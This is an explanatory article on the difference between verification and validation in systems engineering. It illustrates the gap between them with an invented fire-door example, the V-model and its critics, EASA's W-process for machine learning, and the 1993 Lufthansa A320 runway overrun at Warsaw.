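# Verification and validation in systems engineering, and the gap between them

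## What verification and validation each check

Verification and validation, often abbreviated together as "V&V", are two checks that engineers make on the systems they build. Verification compares a system with its specification, the written or executable statement of what the system must do. Validation compares it with the need that prompted the specification. Both are part of systems engineering, the discipline of designing complex technical systems and managing them over their whole life. A system can pass verification but fail validation, which means it meets its specification but is useless or even harmful to the people who depend on it. This gap between verification and validation has contributed to aircraft and spacecraft accidents, and it also appears in code, proofs and research that AI systems produce.

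### The standard definitions

Engineering references commonly repeat the definitions in ISO 9000, the quality-management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, cites the 2015 edition as its source for both terms. Electropedia's *verification* (2024) defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Electropedia's *validation* (2024) begins the same way, but requires evidence that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026 and modified some of its definitions.

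The two definitions differ by only a few words. Both call for evidence about requirements, but not the same requirements. Verification concerns "specified requirements", which are the ones on paper. Validation concerns requirements "for a specific intended use", which are whatever must hold for the system to work for its users in their setting, and these may not all have been written down. According to the notes in Electropedia, evidence for verification can come from an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents. Evidence for validation concerns the system's goals in its operational environment, under real or simulated conditions.

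ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the international standard on system life cycles, describes verification and validation as sets of activities. SEBoK, the online *Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge*, quotes the 2015 edition in its entries *Verification (glossary)* and *Validation (glossary)*. Verification checks a system, or part of it, against the characteristics it should have. Validation gives confidence that a system can "accomplish its intended use, goals and objectives" in the intended operational environment. The entries summarize verification as "The system was built right" and validation as "The right system was built."

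NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, describes verification as providing evidence that a product meets every "shall" statement, or binding requirement, in its specification. Validation is done for customers and users, to show that the system works as they expect where they will use it. NASA wants the system's future operators to carry out validation whenever possible.

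Verification and validation use mostly the same methods, but the engineer compares the result with a different reference in each. Snoderly and Faisandier, in *System Verification*, list inspection, analysis, demonstration and test among the techniques of verification, and add that validation uses almost the same ones. They consider confusion between the two terms a practical hazard because developers who mix them up compare their system with the wrong thing.

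### Boehm's two questions

Barry Boehm, a software engineer at TRW, gave the distinction its best-known form as two questions. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the one for validation is "am I building the right product?" GlobalSpec's textbook extract, *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, quotes both from Boehm's 1984 article in *IEEE Software*, *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. He had also covered the subject in a 1979 conference paper, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*.

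The questions use the same words in a different order, so they are easy to remember but also easy to mix up. Their tense matters because both checks can start before the product exists. Boehm's titles concern requirements and design specifications, which are written before there is a product to try, and his stated aim was to catch problems early in the life cycle, while they are still fairly easy to handle. An engineer can therefore validate a draft specification by asking whether a system that met it would be useful to anyone. Engineers repeat both checks at several levels of a project and draw this arrangement as the V-model. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark brought the pair into AI safety in 2015, in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, under the names "verification" and "validity".

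### The fire door

An invented example makes the vague phrase "the right product" more concrete. An electric lock holds a door shut in an office building, but people inside must be able to get out through that door if there is a fire. An engineer specifies that the door must unlock within one second of an alarm signal. In 1,000 trials, a test team sends the lock a signal and times the bolt, and the door passes every trial. Months later, a fire starts in the ceiling space where the signal cable runs. The cable burns through before the alarm goes off, so no signal reaches the lock and the door stays shut.

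The lock worked, and the door met its specification throughout the fire. The specification only required the lock to respond to a signal, and none arrived. More trials would not have helped, because every trial begins with a signal reaching the lock and so does not test the cable. Another 10,000 trials would only reduce the statistical doubt that remains after 1,000 successes, since a lock that fails three times in every thousand would still pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty.

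Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, together with Carl and Elsa Gunter, published a way of stating what went wrong here in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000). They keep apart the requirement R, which describes what people want to be true in the world, and the specification S, which describes how the system behaves at its boundary. Between them stand the domain assumptions W: beliefs about the world or the users that must hold if meeting the specification is to meet the need. The relation among them is

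W, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S taken together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of course slides from the University of Waterloo, call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula and write D, for domain knowledge, in place of W. For the door, the letters stand for the following:

- **R:** if there is a fire, the people inside can leave through the door.
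- **S:** the door unlocks within one second of an alarm signal reaching the lock.
- **W:** if there is a fire, an alarm signal reaches the lock while people can still walk to the door, and they can push the door open once it is unlocked.

R follows from W and S together. S alone implies nothing about fires, because it doesn't mention them. The engineer rightly omitted fire from S. As Godfrey and colleagues explain, a specification should refer only to events the system shares with its surroundings, meaning those it can sense or control. This lock senses a voltage on a wire. The requirement is about flames and people, which the lock cannot detect, so some belief about the building has to connect them to the voltage.

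The same slides contain a traffic light whose specification guarantees that crossing directions never show green together. This meets the requirement that crossing traffic not collide only if drivers obey the lights and their cars work. In another example, a city charges a dollar to enter a park and installs a coin-operated turnstile. Even if the turnstile's software is flawless, the city will lose money if people can jump over the fence or burrow under it.

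When R cannot be derived, Godfrey and colleagues tell their students to look for at least one of three faults: the requirement is incorrect or unreasonable, the system does too little, or the engineers have not assumed enough about the environment. This advice doesn't catch the problem with the fire door, where the derivation succeeds but part of W is false. Adding assumptions is also an easy way to complete a derivation, whether or not they are true. If W includes the assumption that no fire will start, then R follows for any door, even one that is welded shut. Somebody has to inspect the building to learn whether W is true, because the derivation shows only that R follows from W and S.

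Verification tests the system against S. Validation must also establish whether W is true and whether R is what people need. An engineer could have found the problem with the door without touching the lock, by tracing the cable's route, looking up its fire rating, or burning a length of it on a test rig.

Godfrey and colleagues advise engineers to go through the assumptions one at a time and decide whether the system should detect and handle the failure of each, based on how likely the failure is and how serious it would be. Where power cuts are common, for example, a traffic light's specification might add a backup battery so that the light can flash red in all directions, which turns the crossing into an all-way stop. Similarly, the door's new S would require the lock to open when an alarm signal arrives or when the line goes dead. W would then need to assume only that a fire will either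 set off the alarm or break the line. That assumption could still be false, because a damaged cable might short-circuit and keep supplying the voltage that holds the lock shut. The door would also open whenever the line failed for any other reason, which a burglar could exploit.

### Four outcomes

The two checks use different references, so a system can pass both, fail both, or pass either one alone. The door can illustrate all four results.

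| | Passes validation | Fails validation |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes verification** | The door unlocks within a second of the signal, and the cable survives the fire. People get out. | The door unlocks within a second in all 1,000 trials, but the cable burns first. People stay trapped. |
| **Fails verification** | The door takes a second and a half to unlock, and the cable survives the fire. People get out. | The bolt jams in the trials, and it jams again in the fire. People stay trapped. |

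The jammed bolt is the easiest fault to deal with, because the trials reveal it before anybody's life depends on the door. The burnt cable is an example of the gap between verification and validation. According to NASA's chapter, a product that passes verification but then fails validation can lead to delay, extensive rework, compromises with the customer and, in some cases, cancellation of the project. The chapter's main advice is to write a solid concept of operations (a description of how people will use the system) early and to talk to stakeholders often.

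The slow door is a stranger case, and the handbooks barely allow for it. NASA lists a product that has already passed verification among the inputs to validation, and Snoderly and Faisandier likewise write that validation presupposes earlier verification. A project that follows this order strictly will reject the slow door before anyone finds out that it would have served its users well. The one-second requirement was probably stricter than people needed, since nobody hurrying down a corridor would notice the extra half second.

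Whether to relax the figure or replace the lock depends on why the figure is there. For example, another engineer may have relied on it when setting the timing of the smoke fans. The door's specification is then one of the domain assumptions behind the fans, and violating it may cause harm elsewhere even if it causes none at the door. Judging whether a violation is harmless therefore requires some knowledge of the rest of the system.

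Even the door that passes both checks has passed only under the conditions in which it was checked. Faisandier and Adcock warn in *System Validation* that a result that complies in one environment may not comply in another, and they advise treating no result as definitive until the complete system is running in its real surroundings. If a builder reroutes the cable through the kitchen ceiling next year, W may become false even though the lock and its specification haven't changed.

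### Stated needs and actual needs

R can also be wrong. Suppose the building has a fireproof cable and a fast lock, but the door opens onto a courtyard with a padlocked gate. W is true, the system meets S, and R is satisfied because everyone can leave through the door. But R is the wrong requirement, because people need to reach safety and the gate keeps them in the courtyard.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the current edition of 15288, defines a requirement as a "statement which translates or expresses a need", and a requirement can translate a need badly. The standard defines a stakeholder broadly, as any person or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in a system, and its examples include people whom the system affects for the worse. A note adds that stakeholders' interests can conflict. The owner who approves the requirements for the door may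 be thinking mainly about theft, and the cleaner who works there at night was probably not consulted.

Definitions of validation differ on whether a system is checked against stakeholders' needs or against written requirements. SEBoK quotes the Project Management Institute's definition of validation as the assurance that a product "meets the needs of the customer and other identified stakeholders". SEBoK's comment on the ISO 9000 wording is narrower and refers to needs "as stated and agreed". Faisandier and Adcock write that validating a system means demonstrating that it satisfies its system requirements and eventually the stakeholders' requirements, "depending on contractual practices". *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* (Collofello, 1988), a teaching module for software engineers, uses a still narrower definition: evaluating software at the end of development to make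 sure that it is free from failures and complies with its requirements. If the one-second rule is the only requirement in the contract, the door with the burnt cable passes validation under this definition. Industry standards also vary in how they use the term.

The narrow reading has real advantages for deciding whether a supplier gets paid. Agreed text doesn't change, whereas a customer can keep discovering new needs, and a supplier cannot fairly be held to a need that nobody mentioned. Compliance with a text is also easier to settle. Snoderly and Faisandier observe that comparison in verification is generally binary, while validation may require a value judgement about whether a result is acceptable.

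The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes that a supplier can agree requirements with a customer and fulfil them all, and the customer may still not be very satisfied. The software-testing theorist William Howden went further. Collofello reports his view that there are no absolute proofs of correctness, only proofs that one description of a product is equivalent to another. Such a proof gives grounds for calling the product correct only if the specification reflects exactly what the user expects. By the same reasoning, a check against agreed stakeholder requirements is another verification, with those requirements in place of the specification. The distinction between verification and validation is useful only if validation has the stricter meaning of confirming with evidence that an output serves its intended use for the people who need it.

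Under the stricter meaning, the requirements themselves need validating. Several of the same references include this step, even some that allow the narrow reading elsewhere. Faisandier and Adcock write that validation also confirms that stakeholder requirements are correctly defined, including that each is justified, complete and relevant to what stakeholders expect. NASA's software engineering handbook describes validation as one way to ensure that the requirements define the need completely and correctly.

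Nobody can inspect a need directly, so the evidence comes from what people report and from watching them use the system. NASA's systems engineering chapter recommends real end users where possible, or otherwise stand-ins with the right body size, skills, training, clothing and tools. In one of its examples, engineers can validate the expectation that a pilot can read the controls in low light by dimming the lights in a cockpit mock-up and having a pilot carry out flight tasks. The equivalent for the fire door is an evacuation drill with the people who work in the building, including the night cleaner, that ends only when everyone has reached the street. The drill would reveal the padlocked gate but not the problem with the cable, because nothing burns in a drill, so the assumptions in W need a separate check.

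## Where each check sits in the V-model

The V-model is a V-shaped diagram of a development project, with time running from left to right. Engineers work down the left side, defining the system in more and more detail, from what stakeholders need to how each part will work. They build the parts at the bottom. They then work up the right side, joining the parts and checking the result at each level against a document from the same level on the left. Verification takes up most of the right side, and validation sits at the top, opposite the stakeholders' needs.

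A lock is too small a system to fill every level of the V-model, so this section uses the whole fire exit as its example: a smoke detector, an alarm panel, a cable, the lock and the door.

| Left side, from the top down | What it contains for the fire exit | Right-side check that refers to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stakeholder needs** | In a fire, everyone inside can reach safety. On other days, the door keeps thieves out. | **Validation in use:** the people who work in the building hold an evacuation drill. |
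| **System requirements** | A person can push the door open within ten seconds of smoke reaching the detector. | **System verification:** a tester releases smoke at the detector and times the door. |
| **Derived requirements** | The detector responds within eight seconds, the panel within one and the lock within one. The panel and the lock use the same voltage. | **Integration tests:** a tester connects the parts and checks that they work together. |
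| **Design** | Drawings show the lock's circuit, bolt and spring, and the cable's route through the ceiling. | **Part tests:** a tester checks each part alone on a bench. |

### Down the left side

The needs at the top of the V are those of the staff, the night cleaner and the owner who worries about theft. Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues warn in *Vee Life Cycle Model* that a team that doesn't properly understand these needs may build a system that solves the wrong problem. System requirements turn the needs into measurable statements about the whole exit. Part of a need can be lost even at this step. Here "reach safety" has become "push the door open", which leaves out the padlocked gate in the courtyard.

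The engineer then divides the ten seconds among the parts, and a figure like the lock's one second can come from this division. If the lock takes a second and a half, the exit may need 10.5 seconds and miss its requirement. The engineer can replace the lock, or keep it and buy a detector that responds in 7.5 seconds.

A signal crosses the cable almost instantly, so the cable gets no share of the ten seconds. This makes it easy to leave the cable out of the derived requirements altogether, which is how the fault enters the project. The engineer who designs the lock treats the arrival of a signal as a domain assumption. But the cable is one of the parts of the whole exit, so the engineer responsible for the exit should turn that assumption into a requirement that the cable keep carrying the signal for, say, 30 minutes in a fire. Many domain assumptions can become requirements one level up in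 this way. Others can't, such as the assumption that people will be able to push the door, because people aren't a part that a supplier can build to a requirement.

At the bottom of the left side, designers settle the details. A draughtsman routes the cable through the ceiling space because that is the shortest path and no requirement rules it out.

### Up the right side

The 1,000 trials of the lock are part tests. They compare the lock with both its derived requirement and its drawings, so the levels at the bottom of the V are paired less strictly than the table shows. Integration tests check for faults between parts. A panel that sends 12 volts and a lock that needs 24 can both pass their bench tests and still fail when a tester connects them.

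For system verification, the tester sprays artificial smoke at the detector and waits for the door to unlock. The exit passes because artificial smoke doesn't burn cables. In the evacuation drill at the top right of the V, people discover the padlocked gate, but they won't discover the cable problem unless the drill includes a real fire in the ceiling. The project has now completed every check on the right side of the V, and the cable will still fail in a fire. IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* traces such failures to the left side, where engineers derive requirements imperfectly.

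Faisandier and Adcock divide the top of the V's right side into "final validation", which engineers carry out on the complete system in an industrial setting as close as possible to the real one, and "operational validation", which they carry out where people will actually use the system. They say a project also needs the lower levels because engineers who checked a complex system only once, at the end, could find that something was wrong but not work out the cause. If the drill were the first test of the fire exit and the door stayed shut, the fault might be in any part of the exit.

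Each part can also have its own V. The lock's manufacturer has customers, requirements, a design and tests, and treats the exit's engineer as a stakeholder. Kevin Forsberg, Harold Mooz and Howard Cotterman drew this arrangement as the "Dual Vee" in 2005, and SEBoK reproduces their diagram.

### Where the V came from

It is uncertain who first drew the V-model. Halligan (2022), in *Description of the Wedge Model*, writes that NASA may have defined it in the 1960s, and that Boehm repeated it in 1979 and Paul Rook in 1986. Some histories also credit engineers at Hughes Aircraft, who were preparing a bid for a US air traffic control system around 1982.

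The software V-chart in Boehm's 1979 paper separated the two checks at the requirements baseline, the version of the requirements that a project has approved and will change only by a formal decision. Verification compares the design and code with the baseline, and if they fail, somebody must correct them. Validation can find that the baseline itself needs to change. In this sense, timing the slow lock and sending it back for repair is verification, while finding out that nobody needs the door to open so quickly and rewriting the requirement is validation.

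Rook, who worked at GEC Software in London, wrote *Controlling software projects* (1986) for managers. The paper describes an industry that was imposing more structure and discipline on developers to make them more efficient and their software more reliable. The V-model suits that purpose because every level ends with a document or test result that a manager can ask to see.

Forsberg and Mooz extended the V from software to whole systems in a 1991 conference paper, *The Relationship of Systems Engineering to the Project Cycle*. According to SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2025), their V starts with user needs at the upper left and ends with a "User-validated system" at the upper right.

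The German V-Modell has a separate history, and its V stands for *Vorgehensmodell*, or "process model". It is a government standard for running projects and contains far more than a diagram. Prechelt, in lecture slides from the Freie Universität Berlin, writes that it began with a defence ministry project in 1986 and that the interior ministry accepted it in 1993, though other accounts date the acceptance to 1992. A 1997 revision adapted it to iterative development. Its successor, the V-Modell XT, was launched at a ceremony at the Technische Universität München on 4 February 2005. Project managers can tailor it by removing the parts they don't need. ITZBund, the German government's IT centre, published *V-Modell XT Bund* (2019) as the reference model for system development in the federal administration.

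### Validation before anything is built

The handbooks treat validation as a continuing activity, although drawing it only at the top right of the V makes it look like the last step. Faisandier and Adcock describe it as running alongside both definition and building, and list waiting until the end of the project among its main pitfalls. Boehm made "perform continuous validation" the second principle in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*. NASA's software handbook tells projects to validate all their requirements, including those for components, interfaces and reused software.

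The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the field's professional society, has a diagram that separates these checks. INCOSE's *Verification and Validation in Context* derives from a 2017 paper by Michael Ryan and Lou Wheatcraft. It attaches both a verification and a validation to the needs, the requirements, the design, the finished system and the system in operation. For a design, the validation question is "Do we have the right design?" For a system already in use, it is "Do we still have the right system?" The fire exit could go through all ten checks:

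| What engineers check | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs** | The list of needs is clear and follows the company's rules for writing one. | The owner and the night cleaner confirm that the list describes what they need. |
| **Requirements** | Each requirement contains a figure that somebody can measure. | A fire officer confirms that ten seconds is fast enough, and asks where the door leads. |
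| **Design** | The response times of the parts add up to ten seconds or less. | An engineer traces the cable on the drawing and asks what a fire in the ceiling would do to it. |
| **Finished system** | The door opens within ten seconds of artificial smoke reaching the detector. | Everyone reaches the street in a drill. |
| **System in operation** | The exit passes the same smoke test every year. | After building work, an engineer checks whether the cable's new route is still safe. |

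In this table, both faults in the fire exit are found before anyone buys a lock. The fire officer finds the problem with the gate in a conversation, and the engineer finds the problem with the cable after an hour with a drawing.

On the left side of INCOSE's diagram, engineers verify a design by comparing it with the requirements it has to meet and with their own organisation's rules for design work. A set of requirements can follow every drafting rule and still leave out the cable.

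Sources disagree about what "design validation" means, which the diagram doesn't show. Faisandier and Adcock define validating a design as demonstrating that it satisfies its system requirements, which INCOSE calls design verification. Under their definition, the route through the ceiling passes, because no system requirement mentions fire damage. Anyone who wants the route itself questioned has to ask for that explicitly, whichever term the project uses.

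Formal reviews are scheduled occasions for early validation. Fairley and colleagues describe a system requirements review, at which a project verifies and validates its requirements before detailed design begins. A preliminary design review follows the first round of design work and a critical design review follows the last, and both cover the requirements again along with the design. Someone should ask about the cable at these reviews, but if only lock engineers attend, they may not think of it.

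Planning the later checks early also exposes bad requirements. Faisandier and Adcock advise engineers to start drafting the validation plan as soon as they know the first requirements, because having to write down how a requirement will be checked helps reveal the ones that can't be. For example, nobody can check "The door shall open promptly" because it doesn't say how quickly. Faisandier and Adcock also warn against relying on tests alone, since engineers can analyse and inspect a design that exists only on paper but can't test it. Besides tests, NASA's list of validation products includes physical models, simulations, peer reviews and dry runs of procedures.

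### What aviation and medicine call validation

Industries place the word "validation" at different points on the V. In civil aviation it belongs mainly on the left side. ARP4754B (2023), the standards body SAE International's guidelines for developing civil aircraft and their systems, uses "validation" to mean determining that requirements are correct and complete, and "verification" to mean evaluating what engineers build to meet them. Tests of a finished aircraft, including those flown by a pilot, therefore count mainly as verification.

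Checking requirements for correctness takes different work from checking them for completeness. The lock's one-second requirement is correct in that it fits the ten-second total, but the set of requirements is incomplete because none of them covers the cable. An engineer can check whether a requirement is correct by reading it and tracing it to its source. To find a missing requirement, someone has to start from something other than the existing requirements, for example by listing everything a fire might destroy and checking that a requirement covers each item.

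In systems engineering generally, a "derived requirement" can be any requirement on a part that engineers work out from a higher-level one, such as the lock's one second. Aviation engineers use the term more narrowly. In ARP4754B, it means a requirement that comes from a design decision and doesn't trace directly to a higher-level requirement. For instance, choosing an electric lock creates a requirement for a power supply that no stakeholder asked for. Such requirements need particular care in validation because there is no higher-level requirement to compare them with.

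US rules for medical devices place validation near the top right of the V. From 1997 until early 2026, the Quality System Regulation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required manufacturers to validate a design by testing production units, or their equivalents, "under actual or simulated use conditions" to make sure that devices conformed to users' needs and intended uses. The regulation separately required manufacturers to verify that the design met its input requirements.

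The Quality Management System Regulation replaced that text on 2 February 2026. It incorporates an international standard, ISO 13485:2016, into US law by reference, so the duty to validate a design now comes from clause 7.3.7 of the standard. Manufacturers must follow a documented plan with acceptance criteria, use representative product, record why they chose those units and finish before they release the device to customers. If a device has to connect to another device for its intended use, the validation must cover the two together. The clause omits the words about actual or simulated use, but this changes the wording more than the duty. A manufacturer must still show that the product can meet the requirements of its intended use, which is hard to do without some trial of that use.

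The same sentence can therefore mean different things to different engineers. An aviation engineer would read "The supplier validated the fire exit" to mean that somebody had examined the requirements, perhaps before the exit existed, while a medical device engineer would take it to mean that people had tried out the finished exit. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, since examining the requirements may reveal the cable and a trial with people may reveal the gate.

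### The complaint that the V finds wrong requirements late

The V pairs a project's first document with its last check. A tester may catch a mistake in the lock's circuit on the bench within days, but a mistake in the stakeholder needs can go unnoticed until the drill, after the builder has hung a door on every floor. Boehm's often-repeated estimate is that correcting a requirements error in working software can cost 100 times as much as correcting it in the draft requirements. That figure comes from large projects of the 1970s, and he found a much lower ratio for small ones, but it is plausible that late corrections also cost more in anything made of steel and concrete.

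Schedules make the problem worse. If the early stages overrun and the delivery date stays fixed, the project has less time for testing, and the checks at the top of the right side come last. Critics also complain that testers who write their scripts from the left-hand documents look for what those documents led them to expect, which is a weakness of the 1,000 trials of the lock.

Another objection is that the usual drawing leaves out most of the checks. Project Performance International's *Articles & Presentations* describes the common V, which compares each element on the right with its requirements on the left, as valuable but very limited. The training firm instead offers Halligan's "Wedge Model", which adds the verification and validation of requirements and designs, and allows for a system built in several rounds.

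Defenders reply that the V shows which document each check refers to, and was never meant to keep users away until the end. In the Forsberg and Mooz tradition, a project can't move backwards in time, but it can move up and down between levels at any moment. Fairley and colleagues describe a vertical, two-headed arrow for this movement. The upward half stands for "in-process validation", in which developers keep going back to the users while they work out the details. On hardware projects, they do this through frequent reviews and sometimes an on-site customer representative. The reply describes the original diagram fairly, but it is less convincing as a defence of the simplified copies that omit the arrow, because a team that follows one literally won't meet its users until the end.

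Prototypes are a more concrete remedy. Fairley and colleagues recommend using models and prototypes at the concept stage to clarify what stakeholders need before a project settles on a design. For the fire exit, a plywood door with a hand-operated latch would be enough. If the engineer puts it in the real doorway and asks the staff to leave the building, they will walk into the courtyard and find the gate within a minute. But the plywood door has no cable, so this trial can't test it. A prototype tests only the assumptions it reproduces, and users' approval of a mock-up may make the project team overconfident.

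A project can also go through several small Vs instead of one large one. Boehm's spiral model of 1988 took this approach to software. He argued that many projects had failed because they carried out their phases in the wrong order, and he wanted a process model to specify when prototypes and validation tasks should come. NASA does something similar within a conventional project. Its engineers return to the left side of the process in successive phases. In Phase C, where they finish the detailed design, they also update the requirements again and finish validating the concept of operations. In a first pass at the fire exit, the engineer might fit a cheap lock to one door on one floor, hold a drill there, and correct the requirements before ordering the other doors.

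Repetition works best where another pass is easy, which is why software teams adopted it more readily than builders did. It also depends on which check ends each pass. A team that ends every small V with system verification, but brings in the users only after the last one, will still learn about the gate at the end because it has repeated verification without repeating validation.

The guidance for ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 has moved toward the critics' position. In 2024, ISO/IEC/IEEE removed an annex on "engineering views and the Vee" from the guidelines for applying the standard and added material on agile development and DevOps, which both rely on short, repeated cycles. The standard itself retains the comparisons that the V depicts, with separate processes for verification and validation.

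### A W for machine learning

The V relies on engineers being able to break a requirement down until each piece is small enough to design. Machine learning doesn't fit this approach well, because a model's behaviour comes from its training data. In a paper for aviation authorities in the Asia-Pacific region, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) notes that engineers may be unable to describe such behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level, as they do for conventional systems.

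EASA's answer is a W-shaped process that came out of its first joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine learning for aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, the W adapts the V by adding "learning assurance", a procedure for managing the data and the training, along with steps to verify them.

Suppose that the fire exit's smoke detector is now a camera with a neural network. The requirement on the part stays the same, a signal within eight seconds, but no engineer can derive from it what each of the network's millions of numerical weights should be. The W replaces that missing level with the following steps:

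1. **Down:** engineers write requirements for the data, such as images of thin smoke, dark corridors and steam from a kettle. They collect the images and train the network.
2. **Up:** they verify the trained network on images that they kept out of the training.
3. **Down again:** they convert the network to run on the small chip inside the camera, which may change its behaviour slightly.
4. **Up again:** they verify the converted network and compare the finished part with its original requirement. They also make an independent check of the data and the training.

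The camera then joins the other parts at integration, and the project continues up the right side of the ordinary V.

The W mostly adds verification. The data can meet all of its requirements and the network can score well on the held-back images, but the camera may still miss smoke at night if nobody asked for images of dark corridors. Much therefore depends on the operational design domain, the description of the conditions in which the model has to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) sets out a method for writing this description in line with EASA's guidelines. Werner applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data, and obtained a more detailed description than others had produced for the same use. More detail gives reviewers more to examine, but the description can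 still omit an important condition.

The W is part of EASA's guidance but not yet part of a binding rule. The agency has revised it along with its concept papers on AI, and EASA's research project on approving machine learning applications used it as a reference. Issue 2 of the concept paper appeared in March 2024. A proposed Issue 3, published on 3 June 2026, extended the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA is developing formal rules separately, and on 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework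 to individual areas of aviation.

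## The Airbus that did not register its landing, Warsaw 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw's Okęcie airport, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The Airbus A320's braking devices did not respond to the pilots for nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway. The control system was meeting its specification, but as with the fire door, the specification relied on a false assumption about the physical world. The system released the most powerful braking devices only when sensors in the landing gear indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, which they did not do during those nine seconds.

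### The landing

*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) reconstructs the landing from the flight recorders. The captain at the controls was completing a check after 90 days without flying, and an instructor captain in the right-hand seat commanded the flight.

Aircraft landing ahead of the Airbus had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce the wings' lift close to the ground. Pilots who expect windshear often fly faster to keep some speed in reserve. Ladkin's *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that if the loss of speed never comes, the aircraft comes in fast and the lift from its wings keeps it floating over the runway.

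The tower reported a wind that would have given flight 2904 a slight headwind. But a cold front was crossing the airport, and the wind had shifted behind the aircraft. At touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots (33 km/h), above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots. The normal landing speed at its weight was 130 knots, but it passed a height of 50 feet at an airspeed of 159 knots and a ground speed of 172 knots.

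The pilot banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Speed over the ground | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | The right main wheels touch the runway. |
| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | The nose wheels touch. |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | The pilots select full reverse thrust. |
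| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | The sensor on the left main leg registers the ground. |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | The spoilers reach full extension. |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | The engines reach full reverse thrust. |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | The aircraft leaves the runway. |
| 34 | 2,890 m | 58 knots | It hits the embankment. |

The pilot also tried the wheel brakes straight after first contact. When nothing happened, he asked the instructor to help. The brakes began to work about 13 seconds after first contact, but were weak because the tyres were aquaplaning, or skating on a film of water. Near the end of the runway he steered right to avoid the embankment. The nose swung round, but the aircraft kept sliding in almost the same direction.

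The impact broke the fuel tanks and started a fire. The instructor died in the collision. One passenger, probably too badly hurt to leave his seat, died after breathing in carbon monoxide. Another 51 people suffered serious injuries. The other 63 passengers got out, many with help from one another.

### How the aircraft detected the ground

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wings after landing. They destroy the wings' lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels and lets the brakes grip. Thrust reversers direct part of the engines' thrust forwards. Deploying either in flight is dangerous, and O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, describes reverse thrust in the air as catastrophic. In 1991, a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 shortly after it left Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died.

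The A320's designers therefore made the devices depend on evidence that the aircraft had landed. The commission describes these conditions:

| Device | Condition for it to work once the pilots select it |
|---|---|
| **Ground spoilers** | The shock absorbers on both main legs are compressed, which takes at least 6.3 tonnes on each, or the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots. |
| **Thrust reversers** | The shock absorbers on both main legs are compressed. |
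| **Wheel brakes** | The wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates. |

The pilots had no way to override the conditions on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency.

Accounts of the logic differ in detail. Elsewhere in its report, the commission gives 72 knots as the wheel speed that released the brakes. Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, rewrote the crew manual's description of the braking system in formal notation and found the description ambiguous and incomplete. But every version depends on some combination of weight on the landing gear and wheel speed, and flight 2904 had too little of either.

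Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated how much weight was on the wheels. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes. When the nose wheels touched, at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes, leaving 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both main shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes, so the aircraft would have failed the test even with its wings level. Leyman calculated that a level landing would still have delayed braking by about four seconds, until the airspeed had fallen to about 143 knots. With one wing held high, the delay was nine seconds.

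Wheel speed could also trigger the spoilers, but the right wheels were aquaplaning and the left ones were barely touching the runway, if at all. The spoilers therefore could not deploy until there was weight on the wheels, which the aircraft needed the spoilers to provide.

### The assumption that failed

Michael Jackson, one of the authors of the relation W, S ⊢ R, made the A320's braking logic a standard example in requirements engineering, in a keynote talk and a book that both appeared in 1995. Applied to the spoilers and reversers, the three letters stand for the following:

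- **R:** the pilots can use the spoilers and reversers whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway after landing, and never in flight.
- **S:** the system releases each device when, and only when, the sensors give the readings in the table above.
- **W:** the sensors give those readings when, and only when, the aircraft is moving along the runway after landing.

R again follows from W and S, but W contains two claims. One is that the sensors never indicate that the aircraft is on the ground while it is flying. Preventing a disaster like the one near Bangkok depends on this claim, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted it. The other is that the sensors always indicate that the aircraft is on the ground once it is rolling along the runway. At Warsaw this was false for nine seconds, during which the aircraft covered 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway.

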